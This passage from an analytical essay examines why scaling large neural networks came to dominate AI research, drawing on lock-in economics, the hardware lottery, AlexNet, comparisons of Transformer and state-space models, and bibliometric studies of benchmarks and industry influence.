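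Her strongest claim is that there was "no scientific basis" for choosing to scale. That is defensible for some of Sutskever's forecasts in 2017, but not for GPT-3, by which time two companies had measured power laws. She also told Drilled that before ChatGPT the field was heading in "the exact opposite direction", towards tiny models. Many researchers were trying to make models smaller, but the largest models were growing quickly throughout this period at several companies. She can fairly say that other directions were open, and she gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialised program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

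Deck admires the book but doubts that OpenAI was unusual in pursuing scale. He writes that Silicon Valley, led by Google and Meta, has "long prayed at the temple of scale". This is a fair point about business culture, but Deck is writing about user numbers and reach into new markets, and a company can want a billion users while running small models. A culture of growth may have made investors receptive to OpenAI's plan without inspiring it.

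Another objection concerns inevitability. Hao cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who hold that technologies are not inevitable because they advance only when people collectively believe they are worth advancing. A blog post, *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts*, calls this reasoning confused. One problem is that a technology can depend on belief and still be very likely, if the evidence would eventually have persuaded someone. To show that OpenAI's path was avoidable, Hao needs to show that nobody else was about to take it. A reviewer for the Center for Digital Action hesitates for a different reason, thinking it too early to treat the outcome of AI's present course as settled.

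### Without OpenAI

Other companies were building large language models at the same time. The table lists prominent examples from the period between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| CTRL | Salesforce | September 2019 | 1.6 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
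| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| BlenderBot | Facebook | April 2020 | 9.4 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

A month after GPT-3, Google announced GShard, a translation system with 600 billion parameters, though it used only a small part of them for any one word.

The record size for a language model of the ordinary kind grew about elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in early 2021, nine months or so after OpenAI did. The amount of compute was not extraordinary either. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis, AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day. AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much, or about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, and GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23. These estimates are rough,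 but DeepMind had evidently run a program of the same order of size in 2017. GPT-3 was new in using that much compute to predict text.

Nine months is probably too short an estimate of the delay, because the other developers were partly following OpenAI. Google's researchers made the smaller version of BERT, their 2018 language model, the same size as OpenAI's first GPT to compare the two. Nvidia's largest Megatron model used GPT-2's design. After Turing-NLG, the extrapolation did not hold for anyone else. The first models comparable to GPT-3 from other developers appeared in 2021, after GPT-3 had shown that the expense was worthwhile. Without that proof, they would presumably have moved more slowly. A delay of one to three years seems plausible, but there isn't enough evidence to narrow the range.

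The answer also depends on whether the counterfactual removes OpenAI or only its belief in scale. If OpenAI had never existed, Sutskever might well have stayed at Google, where he had worked before and where there were far more chips. Google would have had more money to back his beliefs, but it might have been less willing to do so. Altman recalls that DeepMind and other well-funded rivals could afford to try many things, so OpenAI decided to "pick one and really concentrate". A large laboratory with several promising projects has less reason to stake so much on one of them. It is harder to imagine the same people without the belief, since much of it came from results that everybody in the field could read.

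There is therefore a good case that belief changed the timing of large language models. The case that it changed their direction is weaker, because Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook were already enlarging the same kind of network. OpenAI may have had more influence over how the public encountered them. Google had a chatbot, Meena, by January 2020 but did not release it, and its technical results did not make it inevitable that a rival would put one online for free in 2022.

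### Expectations that make themselves true

Some beliefs help to bring about what they predict. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. A sceptic might argue that scaling likewise won because people believed it would and funded it.

The usual example from computing is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore and usually stated as a doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains how the expectation helped to keep the doubling going. Chipmaking involves many interdependent steps, with different firms supplying the tools and materials for each. These firms must plan changes long before the chips that need them exist, often without knowing what the others are doing. Moore's law gave them all a target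 and a date. Each firm kept to the schedule because it expected the others to, and if it was late it would have nothing to sell to partners who were on time.

Expectation alone could not have sustained Moore's law, because silicon had to allow smaller components and customers had to buy the chips. Within those limits, the pace depended on what people expected, and an industry that had expected a doubling every four years might well have got one. Mody also notes that people have repeatedly reformulated the law to keep it accurate.

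The belief that larger models have lower loss led OpenAI to train GPT-3, which confirmed it, but nobody's confidence could reduce the model's errors on unseen text. If the curve had flattened at 10 billion parameters, GPT-3 would have been an expensive disappointment. A network with 175 billion parameters would have had lower loss even if nobody had believed it, although nobody would have known, whereas the doubling of chip components probably depended on people believing in it.

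The boundary is less clear in practice. Large training runs fail for many reasons, and a team that trusts the curve may keep looking for the fault when a sceptical team would give up. Hao told Brodsky that OpenAI's engineers had to work out how to train across 10,000 chips "in real time", because nobody had done it before. Confidence led OpenAI to fund that work, which helped the engineers reach the performance the method allowed, but it did not determine how high that performance could go.

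Forecasts of spending are much closer to Moore's law. OpenAI's 2018 analysis attributed the growth in compute mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were "willing to pay the economic cost". A laboratory that sees this trend and expects its rivals to continue it has a reason to buy more chips, and those purchases help continue the trend. This is the competitive pressure Srnicek describes, here starting from a shared expectation.

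Whether scaling is better than the alternatives depends partly on what people believe. Belief doesn't change how well large networks perform, but it does affect how good the alternatives become, because methods improve when people work on them. Each success of scaling drew more people, chips and software towards it.

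## Lock-in: graphics chips and the methods that suit them

Path dependence, in which an early lead reinforces itself, is a third kind of explanation for scaling's success. If each new user makes a method more useful to others, the method needs only an early lead to win, even if it was not the best one available and nobody wanted it to win. Merit or money may well have supplied that lead, so path dependence is compatible with both of the main accounts. But it means that a method's dominance today is poor evidence that it was the best choice at the start.

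### How an early lead becomes permanent

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), customers arrive one at a time, choose one of two technologies and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies improve as more people use them. Suppose that a people have already chosen A and b people have chosen B, and that the next customer values the two as follows:

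| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who prefers A | 10 + 2a | 5 + 2b |
| Customer who prefers B | 5 + 2a | 10 + 2b |

If the first three customers all happen to prefer B, they choose it. The fourth prefers A, but A is worth 10 to her and B is now worth 11, so she chooses B too. So does everyone after her, and B's lead keeps growing. A lead of three for either technology settles the outcome. If each new customer is equally likely to be of either type, the two technologies are equally likely to win, and one of them reaches a lead of three after nine customers on average.

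Someone who knew every customer's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. The outcome also becomes hard to reverse. A subsidy of 2 for A would have changed the fourth customer's mind, but once B leads by 20, even a customer who prefers A gets 35 more from B. None of this happens when a technology gets worse as more people use it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so an early lead tends to shrink.

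In this example neither technology is better overall. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same preferences and the worse technology wins. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten users, while B is worth 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first customer takes A, and so does everyone else, even though with 100 users B would be worth 34 and A only 20.

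Arthur concluded that for technologies of this kind "superiority becomes itself a function of adoption or use". He thought petrol cars might be an example. They gained their lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and large manufacturers then switched to petrol. Neural networks have likewise received far more work than their rivals since 2012, so a comparison today partly measures that work. But Arthur assumed that customers can never change their choice, whereas a laboratory can try a different method on its next model. Lock-in in AI therefore depends on things that last longer than one model, such as chips, software and skills.

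### When lock-in is a mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people see harmful lock-in far too often. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish three situations. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may turn out to be worse than an alternative, although nobody could have known that at the time. Or it may persist even though people knew of a better option and could have switched to it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third is a market failure.

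They also doubt that it happens often. An owner of technology B in Arthur's example could offer early customers a discount and recover the money later. Customers who expected 100 others to join them would choose B even without a discount. The best-known historical cases are also weaker than they look. Many people believe that the standard QWERTY keyboard beat a faster layout by August Dvorak, but Dvorak himself supervised a much-cited US Navy study that favoured his layout. Sony's Beta video format had a two-year head start on VHS and still lost, because VHS tapes could record for longer.

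Nobody has shown that a better way to build AI was known and feasible in 2012, so there is no proven failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. But that standard tests whether the market made an avoidable mistake, not what caused the outcome. If cheap graphics chips led researchers to neural networks and away from a method that nobody developed, the chips help explain the outcome even if everyone chose sensibly. The standard is also hard to apply to research, because people usually find out how good a method is by working on it.

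### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that chips and software have often determined which ideas succeed in AI. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available tools, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the long failure of neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989 but did not widely accept deep networks until more than two decades later. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices (tables of numbers), which involves a huge number of small, independent calculations. An ordinary processor (CPU) works through instructions largely in sequence and moves data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which large networks overwhelmed. A few companies and laboratories built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s,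 but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. The field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logic and were also awkward for networks.

Graphics chips solved the hardware problem by accident. They were built to draw scenes by performing the same calculation on many pixels at once, and they can multiply matrices in the same way. *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) describes a network from 2004 that ran 20 times faster on a graphics card, although its programmers had to format their numbers as image textures. Nvidia's CUDA software, released in 2007, made this unnecessary. According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four graphics chips.

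This is good evidence that hardware affected the timing, but weaker evidence that it affected the direction, because the chips removed a handicap from a method that proved very good. Hardware support was not enough for symbolic AI, which had its own computers, called LISP machines. Rella reports that these machines failed partly because of poor performance.

To show that graphics chips now hold back a better idea, we would need a different example. Hooker suggests capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design that was meant to recognize rotated objects better. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on graphics chips and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Nobody knows whether they would have beaten standard networks on hardware that suited them. Hooker acknowledges that, in general, "it is hard to model the counterfactual".

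She expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. By her figures, developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years, which makes commercial sense only if people will use the chip for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for methods that are already popular, which makes those methods cheaper to use. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect an entrepreneur to break this loop if a rival method were much better. The cost would not be a great obstacle for a large firm, which may spend more than that training a single model. But such a firm lacks evidence that the rival method is worth a chip of its own, and that evidence may be hard to get without the chip.

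### AlexNet in 2012

AlexNet best shows how chips, data and an old idea came together. The data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team completed in 2009. It was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image dataset, according to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum. Li's team recruited some 49,000 people to label the pictures through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. In 2010 Li started an annual contest in which programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then labelled new ones, with up to five guesses per photograph. For the first two years, the best entries improved only slightly.

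Ilya Sutskever, then a graduate student at Toronto, believed that neural networks would get better with more data and saw the ImageNet competition as the chance to prove it. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to enter. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for training networks on small images. He extended it to use two graphics cards at once, and spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it at home. Geoffrey Hinton supervised the project. Their network, AlexNet, failed to include the right label among its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

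Most of AlexNet's design was old. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs built the first of a family of networks later known as LeNet, which read handwritten digits. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported an error rate of 1% on digits from US zip codes, after the network had rejected about 9% as too uncertain. Like AlexNet, the network was convolutional and learned by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. The table compares AlexNet with another of the group's 1989 networks.

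| | LeNet-type network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,760 | About 60 million |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Hardware | One workstation | Two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards |
| Training time | Three days | Five to six days |

AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many parameters and 165 times as many training images, but took only about twice as long to train. Its newer techniques included a simpler function inside each unit, which made training faster, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to make the network less likely to memorise its examples. The network's size depended on how much memory the two cards had and how long the team was willing to wait. The team expected faster chips and larger datasets to improve the results.

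This history supports the technical account most strongly. A method that few computer vision researchers used won a public contest by a wide margin. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all of them did afterwards. Most of the corporate money, including Google's purchase of the three winning researchers' company, came after the contest. According to MacKenzie, a typical research project used no more than about eight graphics chips until around 2014.

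Commercial interests played a different part from the one the political-economy account usually gives them. Gamers paid for the chips, Nvidia paid for CUDA, and Amazon ran the labour market that supplied the labels, but none of them was trying to make neural networks beat other methods. Rella adds that cryptocurrency mining helped to pay for better graphics chips. That may be true of later chips, but it can hardly explain AlexNet, which was trained on cards that went on sale in 2010, just as people were starting to mine with graphics chips.

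Arthur's model raises the question of how much depended on chance. Probably not much depended on these particular students. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others had trained on graphics chips in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests, although with smaller datasets. If Krizhevsky had not entered, somebody else would probably have tried the same approach on ImageNet within a few years. Cheap parallel chips mattered far more. Without them, the contest might have gone on for years as it had in 2010 and 2011, with conventional programs making small gains. ImageNet therefore tested each method on the hardware of its day, which happened to suit convolutional networks especially well.

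### Why Transformers suit parallel chips

The same fit between method and chip helps to explain the next change, from recurrent networks to Transformers. A recurrent network such as the LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a summary of what it has read so far, called the hidden state. For each token x_t it calculates a new state

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

where h_(t−1) is the state after the previous token and f is a function that the network learns. The chip can't calculate the 500th state until it has finished the 499th. A passage of 2,048 tokens therefore takes 2,048 steps in a row, however many calculations the chip could do at once. Developers can keep the chip busier by training on many passages together, but only until its memory is full. Rella quotes the Transformer's designers, who wrote in 2017 that this sequential nature "precludes parallelization".

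A Transformer uses attention instead of passing along a hidden state. It gives every token three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the token itself and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. During training the whole passage is already known, so the chip can make all the comparisons at once, as part of one large matrix multiplication. A passage of 2,048 tokens needs about 2.1 million comparisons, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. Attention can therefore need more arithmetic than recurrence, but graphics chips do this kind of arithmetic very quickly.

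The advantage is mostly limited to training. A Transformer generates text one token at a time, as a recurrent network does. It must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, whereas a recurrent network's hidden state stays the same size.

Rella argues that hardware was one reason the field gave up sequential processing. That is very plausible, but chip speed can't explain why, in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison, LSTMs did worse than transformers on words late in a passage. An LSTM compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary, which loses details that attention can look up.

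### Rival designs at equal compute

If Transformers owe their position to an early lead, a rival trained with the same compute and data should do as well or better. The most serious rivals are state-space models, which are recurrent but use a simpler rule:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here A_t and B_t are matrices that may depend on the current token. Because the rule only multiplies the old state and adds to it, two consecutive steps combine into one step of the same form. A chip can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which covers 2,048 tokens in 11 rounds. The best-known model of this kind is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023.

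In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia ran one of the largest comparisons of Transformers and state-space models, training models with 8 billion parameters on identical data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure state-space models matched the Transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy something from the prompt, such as a number from a phone book. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 percentage points.

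Later results support the same conclusion. In 2025 Maximilian Beck and colleagues fitted scaling laws for Transformers and for xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, and found that xLSTM reached a lower loss with the same compute. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM, took part in the study, so it was not a neutral test. Also in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared its hybrid model, Kimi Linear, with a full-attention model trained in the same way. The hybrid did better and used training compute about 1.16 times as efficiently. In 2026 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI reported that its Olmo Hybrid needed about half as many training tokens as its comparable Transformer, Olmo 3, to reach the same score on MMLU, a multi-subject exam.

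So the pure Transformer was probably not the best design developers could have used, but the alternatives are only modestly better. The best ones also keep some attention, which suggests that the Transformer did not succeed only because it suited the hardware. Lock-in has not stopped firms from switching, either. Nvidia and Moonshot both released hybrids within about two years of Mamba, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. But every design in these tests is a large neural network that learns to predict text, so the tests can only show which kind of network to scale up.

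### When the rival runs on the incumbent's chips

"Equal compute" usually means an equal number of operations, which hides differences in speed. Suppose two models each need 10^21 operations, and a chip can do at most 10^15 a second. If the first model uses 40% of that capacity, training takes about 29 days. If the second uses only 8%, training takes about 145 days and costs five times as much. Comparing the models by operations misses this difference, while comparing them by chip-hours penalises the second for running on a chip that suits the first. Reporting both figures would help researchers detect a hardware lottery. A rival method that does better per operation but worse per chip-hour is a good candidate for a chip designed to suit it.

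Even comparing methods by the number of operations they use favors Transformers, because developers have spent years learning which settings work for them. The disagreement between OpenAI's and DeepMind's scaling laws showed that a poorly chosen warm-up period can change an experiment's conclusion. A rival method tested with settings borrowed from Transformers may lose for the same reason, so a loss is weaker evidence than a win would be.

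The tests also leave out designs that never became practical. Gu and Dao wrote special code to keep Mamba's state in the chip's fastest memory, and for Mamba-2 they simplified the equations so that more of the work became matrix multiplication. The state-space models that compete with Transformers today are those that people managed to adapt to graphics chips. Nobody can fairly test a method at 8 billion parameters if current chips handle it badly, and Hooker notes that there was no cheap, easy way to compare an algorithm's performance across several types of hardware.

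Chips do change when enough customers want them to. In 2020 Hooker described pruning, which shrinks a trained network by removing individual weights. It worked well, but existing chips could not take advantage of the gaps it left. Chipmakers were already working on the problem because everyone who used neural networks commercially stood to benefit, whereas capsule networks had no such customers.

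## The narrowing of research: benchmarks and industry money

By the 2020s, almost every serious rival to the Transformer was another large neural network. Twenty years earlier, researchers had been working on many other approaches, including decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions, and support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two categories. Researchers may have left these methods because they performed worse, because industry was putting its money and computers into other methods, or because the field's way of scoring research favoured methods that improved with size, regardless of who was paying. Several teams have tried to find out why, mostly by counting papers.

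### From open-ended grants to benchmarks

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, is the fullest history. They interviewed 45 people, including research managers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft and the US officials who introduced formal testing. They also studied archives from the field's early decades and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They divide the history into three periods: symbolic AI until 1987, benchmarking from 1987 to 2011, and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) from 2012 to 2021.

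In the first period, DARPA gave a few elite universities two or three million dollars a year with hardly any conditions. Researchers disagreed about what intelligence was, and therefore about what counted as progress. They mostly demonstrated their programs on small puzzles. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history the agency commissioned, they relied partly on a speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Much of the research funding disappeared in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for expert systems, which were programs that applied if-then rules collected from specialists.

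Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, had proposed a contest instead in 1985. Each team's program would transcribe recordings that were new to it, and DARPA would count the correct words. The winner would get the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, and a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical program won easily. Researchers in information retrieval and computer vision soon began holding similar contests.

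*State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) links researchers' acceptance of ranking by score to the weak position of speech research at the time. In 1969 John Pierce, an influential executive at Bell Labs, had accused the field of attracting money through "glamor" and "deceit", and funders had listened. Scores gave funders evidence they could check. Many researchers found the ranking childish at first, but they soon began testing their own programs as often as they could. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it "addictive".

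Koch and Peterson argue that this system later favoured scaling, in roughly four steps:

1. Conferences came to expect a new paper to report the best score so far on some benchmark.
2. After 2012, enlarging a neural network was the most reliable way to get a better score.
3. The safest career choice was therefore to start from the current best network and improve it slightly.
4. Methods with other merits, such as needing little data or giving reasons for their answers, got no credit for them in the score.

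The change is visible in how researchers presented results. Papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. Later papers mostly had a table of final scores with the best one in bold. Suppose one method reaches 90% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and a large network reaches 92% with a million. Learning curves would show what each method is good at, but a table of final scores would just rank the network first.

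Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because the field used them for 25 years without settling on one method. By Koch and Peterson's own account, several families of methods coexisted until 2012, each popular at different times. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that researchers moved from neural networks to support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the late 1990s. Similarly, neural machine translation systems existed by 1997, but statistical ones led the benchmarks until better chips, data and training methods let neural systems overtake them.

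As with ImageNet, methods scored well if they suited the data and hardware available at the time. Benchmarks probably made the field switch faster and more completely than if reviewers had weighed several merits at once.

### Did the alternatives shrink?

Koch and Peterson searched for keywords from five approaches to AI and estimated how quickly new papers on each appeared. The rate for deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other methods stayed roughly flat. They write that these other methods "effectively faded away", which is a stronger claim than the data support. In a footnote, they explain that a constant number of papers amounts to a decline in relevance when the field is growing exponentially.

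The difference matters for explaining why research on alternatives shrank. A field might publish 100 papers a year on older methods and 20 on neural networks. If it grows to 1,000 papers a year and still publishes 100 on older methods, their share falls from 83% to 10%, even if nobody has abandoned them. The flat counts suggest that much of the change came from new researchers and new money going to deep learning. But the study counts papers and does not follow careers, so it cannot rule out that many researchers who used older methods switched and others replaced them.

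The timing fits the technical account well, since the surge came directly after AlexNet's victory and before most of the corporate spending. But the counts show only an association between benchmarks and narrowing, because they include no comparison with a similar field that didn't use benchmarks. Speech, vision and other subfields adopted benchmarks at different dates, so a better test would check whether the early adopters also narrowed first once large networks became practical.

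The counts also cover deep learning in general and end two years before GPT-3, so the claim that researchers then settled on scaling rests mainly on the interviews. A principal scientist at Apple said that with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, while conceptual breakthroughs are unpredictable. François Chollet, the creator of a widely used deep-learning library, expected the field to explore new directions only after the current approach had "run out of steam". This is good evidence that managers preferred safe bets. It also shows that scaling was a safe bet because it kept working, so both accounts apply to the same decision.

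Koch and Peterson have since revised their explanation. In their 2024 version, benchmarks came first and created the conditions for deep learning, and large technology firms then took over the research agenda from government. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the later version, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks and deep learning strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which was what large networks did best. Because nobody could explain how the networks worked, reviewers found it harder to judge them by other means and relied even more on benchmark scores.

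The revision explains the 25-year gap better, since in this version benchmarks got part of their influence from deep learning. It is also harder to test, because either side of the loop could have started it. The evidence still consists of interviews, archives and publication data, none of which can show how far the field would have narrowed if conferences had kept asking for learning curves.

### More topics, fewer methods

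A different way to measure narrowing is to look at what papers are about. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post work before peer review, and picked out those on AI. Software grouped words that tend to occur together into 750 topics, of which the team kept 557 after removing vague ones. They then calculated the diversity of each year's papers in several ways. One of their measures, the Rao–Stirling index, is

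D = Σ p_i p_j d_ij

where

- p_i and p_j are the shares of research on topics i and j;
- d_ij is the distance between the two topics, which is larger if they seldom appear in the same paper;
- the sum covers every pair of topics.

If a field splits evenly between two topics at a distance of 0.8, its diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.20. If the distance is only 0.2, its diversity falls to 0.05. A field can therefore lose diversity either by concentrating on a few topics or by working on topics that resemble each other.

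By this measure, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. The result held when Klinger and colleagues used different software and when they drew equal numbers of papers from each year. This counts against the view that deep learning narrowed the field from the start. It may be compatible with Koch and Peterson's finding, because the topics include applications as well as methods. If doctors, security experts and roboticists all adopt the same kind of network, the range of topics grows while the range of methods shrinks. Klinger and colleagues do report that symbolic techniques and statistical methods outside deep learning lost ground.

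In repeated random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, those with a company author were less diverse than the others on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, advertising and the hardware for deep learning, and did relatively little on symbolic methods, health or the social effects of AI.

The difference is less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues estimated how much being a company affected diversity among 188 organisations with at least 75 papers each, after allowing for the number of papers. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of the calculation, but the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, along with Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide.

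Whether Google's research looks unusually narrow depends on the comparison group. The papers without a company author include many that apply AI to medicine or other sciences, which an advertising company wouldn't be expected to cover. Google doesn't look unusual compared with the leading university departments. Industry funding may have narrowed those departments too, as Whittaker's argument about capture implies, or leading researchers everywhere may have moved to the method with the best results. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, and it can't distinguish between these explanations.

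Company papers also receive about twice as many citations as others, according to the same team's estimate, cited in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) also found a significant citation advantage, and it found that authors often failed to disclose conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore steer the field without producing most of its papers. But researchers may cite these papers because the results are better or the software is free, so the citations don't show that company money changed researchers' views.

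### Who could still take part

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed tried to measure a causal effect directly. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 computer science conferences, 10 on AI and 47 on other subjects such as mobile computing and software engineering. They treated AlexNet's unexpected win as a shock that affected some of these conferences but not others.

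Their method, synthetic control, constructs a comparison where no natural one exists. It finds a combination of the other conferences that closely tracks the AI conferences up to 2012, then uses that combination to project what would have happened afterwards without the shock. The estimated effect is the difference between the real figures and the projection. The table gives the average effect in papers per AI conference per year. The first column of figures counts a paper once for every group with an author on it, while the second divides the credit for each paper among its authors.

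| Group | Each paper counted in full | Credit divided |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Ranked 51–100 | +4 (not significant) | −6 |
| Ranked 101–200 | 0 (not significant) | −6 |
| Ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

Most of the firms' extra papers came from working with universities, especially the top 50. By 2019 the gap for the large technology firms had reached about 180 papers per conference. Ahmed and Wahed checked their method by assuming that the shock had happened in 2009, and then that it had hit software engineering. Neither test showed an effect, which makes it less likely that the method was picking up chance patterns.

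The comparison still has two weaknesses. The same organisations publish at both kinds of conference, so if a firm moves its researchers from databases to machine learning, the comparison group falls as the AI group rises, and the effect looks too large. The list of firms also dates from 2018, so it over-represents companies that had grown rich by then, which would probably have published more in any case.

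Even so, this is the best causal evidence in the debate, and it shows that the success of deep learning gave large technology companies a bigger place in research. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divide to access to compute, but their evidence for this is weaker. It comes from the text of the papers, which shows that large firms wrote more about deep learning. Those firms also had more data and could pay higher salaries, either of which might help explain the divide. The study measures who published, so it can't show whether the universities that lost ground had been working on anything different.

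In a 2023 study with Neil Thompson, the same two researchers measured industry's share of the field more broadly. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives the main figures:

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences (at least one industry author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
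| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks (alone or with a university) | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Without a comparison group, these trends are not evidence of cause. The figure for the largest models is the least informative about methods, because it ranks models by size and so mostly measures who could pay for them. In 2013 industry held only about a quarter of the top benchmark results, and the rush to deep learning had already begun. Industry's lead on benchmarks therefore can't have started the rush, though it may well have kept researchers from leaving deep learning.

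The figure for PhDs is consistent with both accounts. Firms may have hired young researchers and then pointed them towards large networks, or they may have hired researchers who already worked on large networks because the networks had begun to make money. The famous cases are of the second kind. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton after AlexNet, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun in 2013, when both had been working on neural networks for decades. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would have to follow the same researchers before and after they changed employers and compare them with similar colleagues who stayed, which none of these studies does. If the movers changed methods and the others didn't, that would be good evidence that industry redirected research.

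### What influential papers value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied how researchers justify their work, using 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They noted every quality presented as desirable in each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, building on past work in 88% and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and two papers mentioned possible harms. Between the two periods, the proportion of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% to 55%.

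Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers define these values in ways that concentrate power. Their numbers alone don't show that industry caused the emphasis on performance. Only four of the 100 papers did not mention performance, so nearly all of the 2008–09 papers must have valued it too, at a time when far fewer papers had corporate authors. The emphasis on performance came before most of the corporate money, as Koch and Peterson's history would predict.

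The sample also includes only successful papers, so it shows what the field rewarded but leaves out work that reviewers rejected or other researchers ignored. The judgements also involved some interpretation. Pairs of readers agreed 87% of the time about individual sentences, but their agreement about whole papers was only moderate on a stricter measure that allows for chance. The more recent *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to find values in abstracts from many parts of computer science. It leaves the connection between those values and funding, the most important question for this debate, to future work.

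### Who sets the tests now

When DARPA started its contests, the organisation that chose the test did not compete in it, but that separation has since weakened. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher who had studied some 400 institutions said that about 12 of them had created the datasets that account for at least half of dataset use in machine learning. Koch and Peterson say that companies and elite universities produce most of the field's benchmarks.

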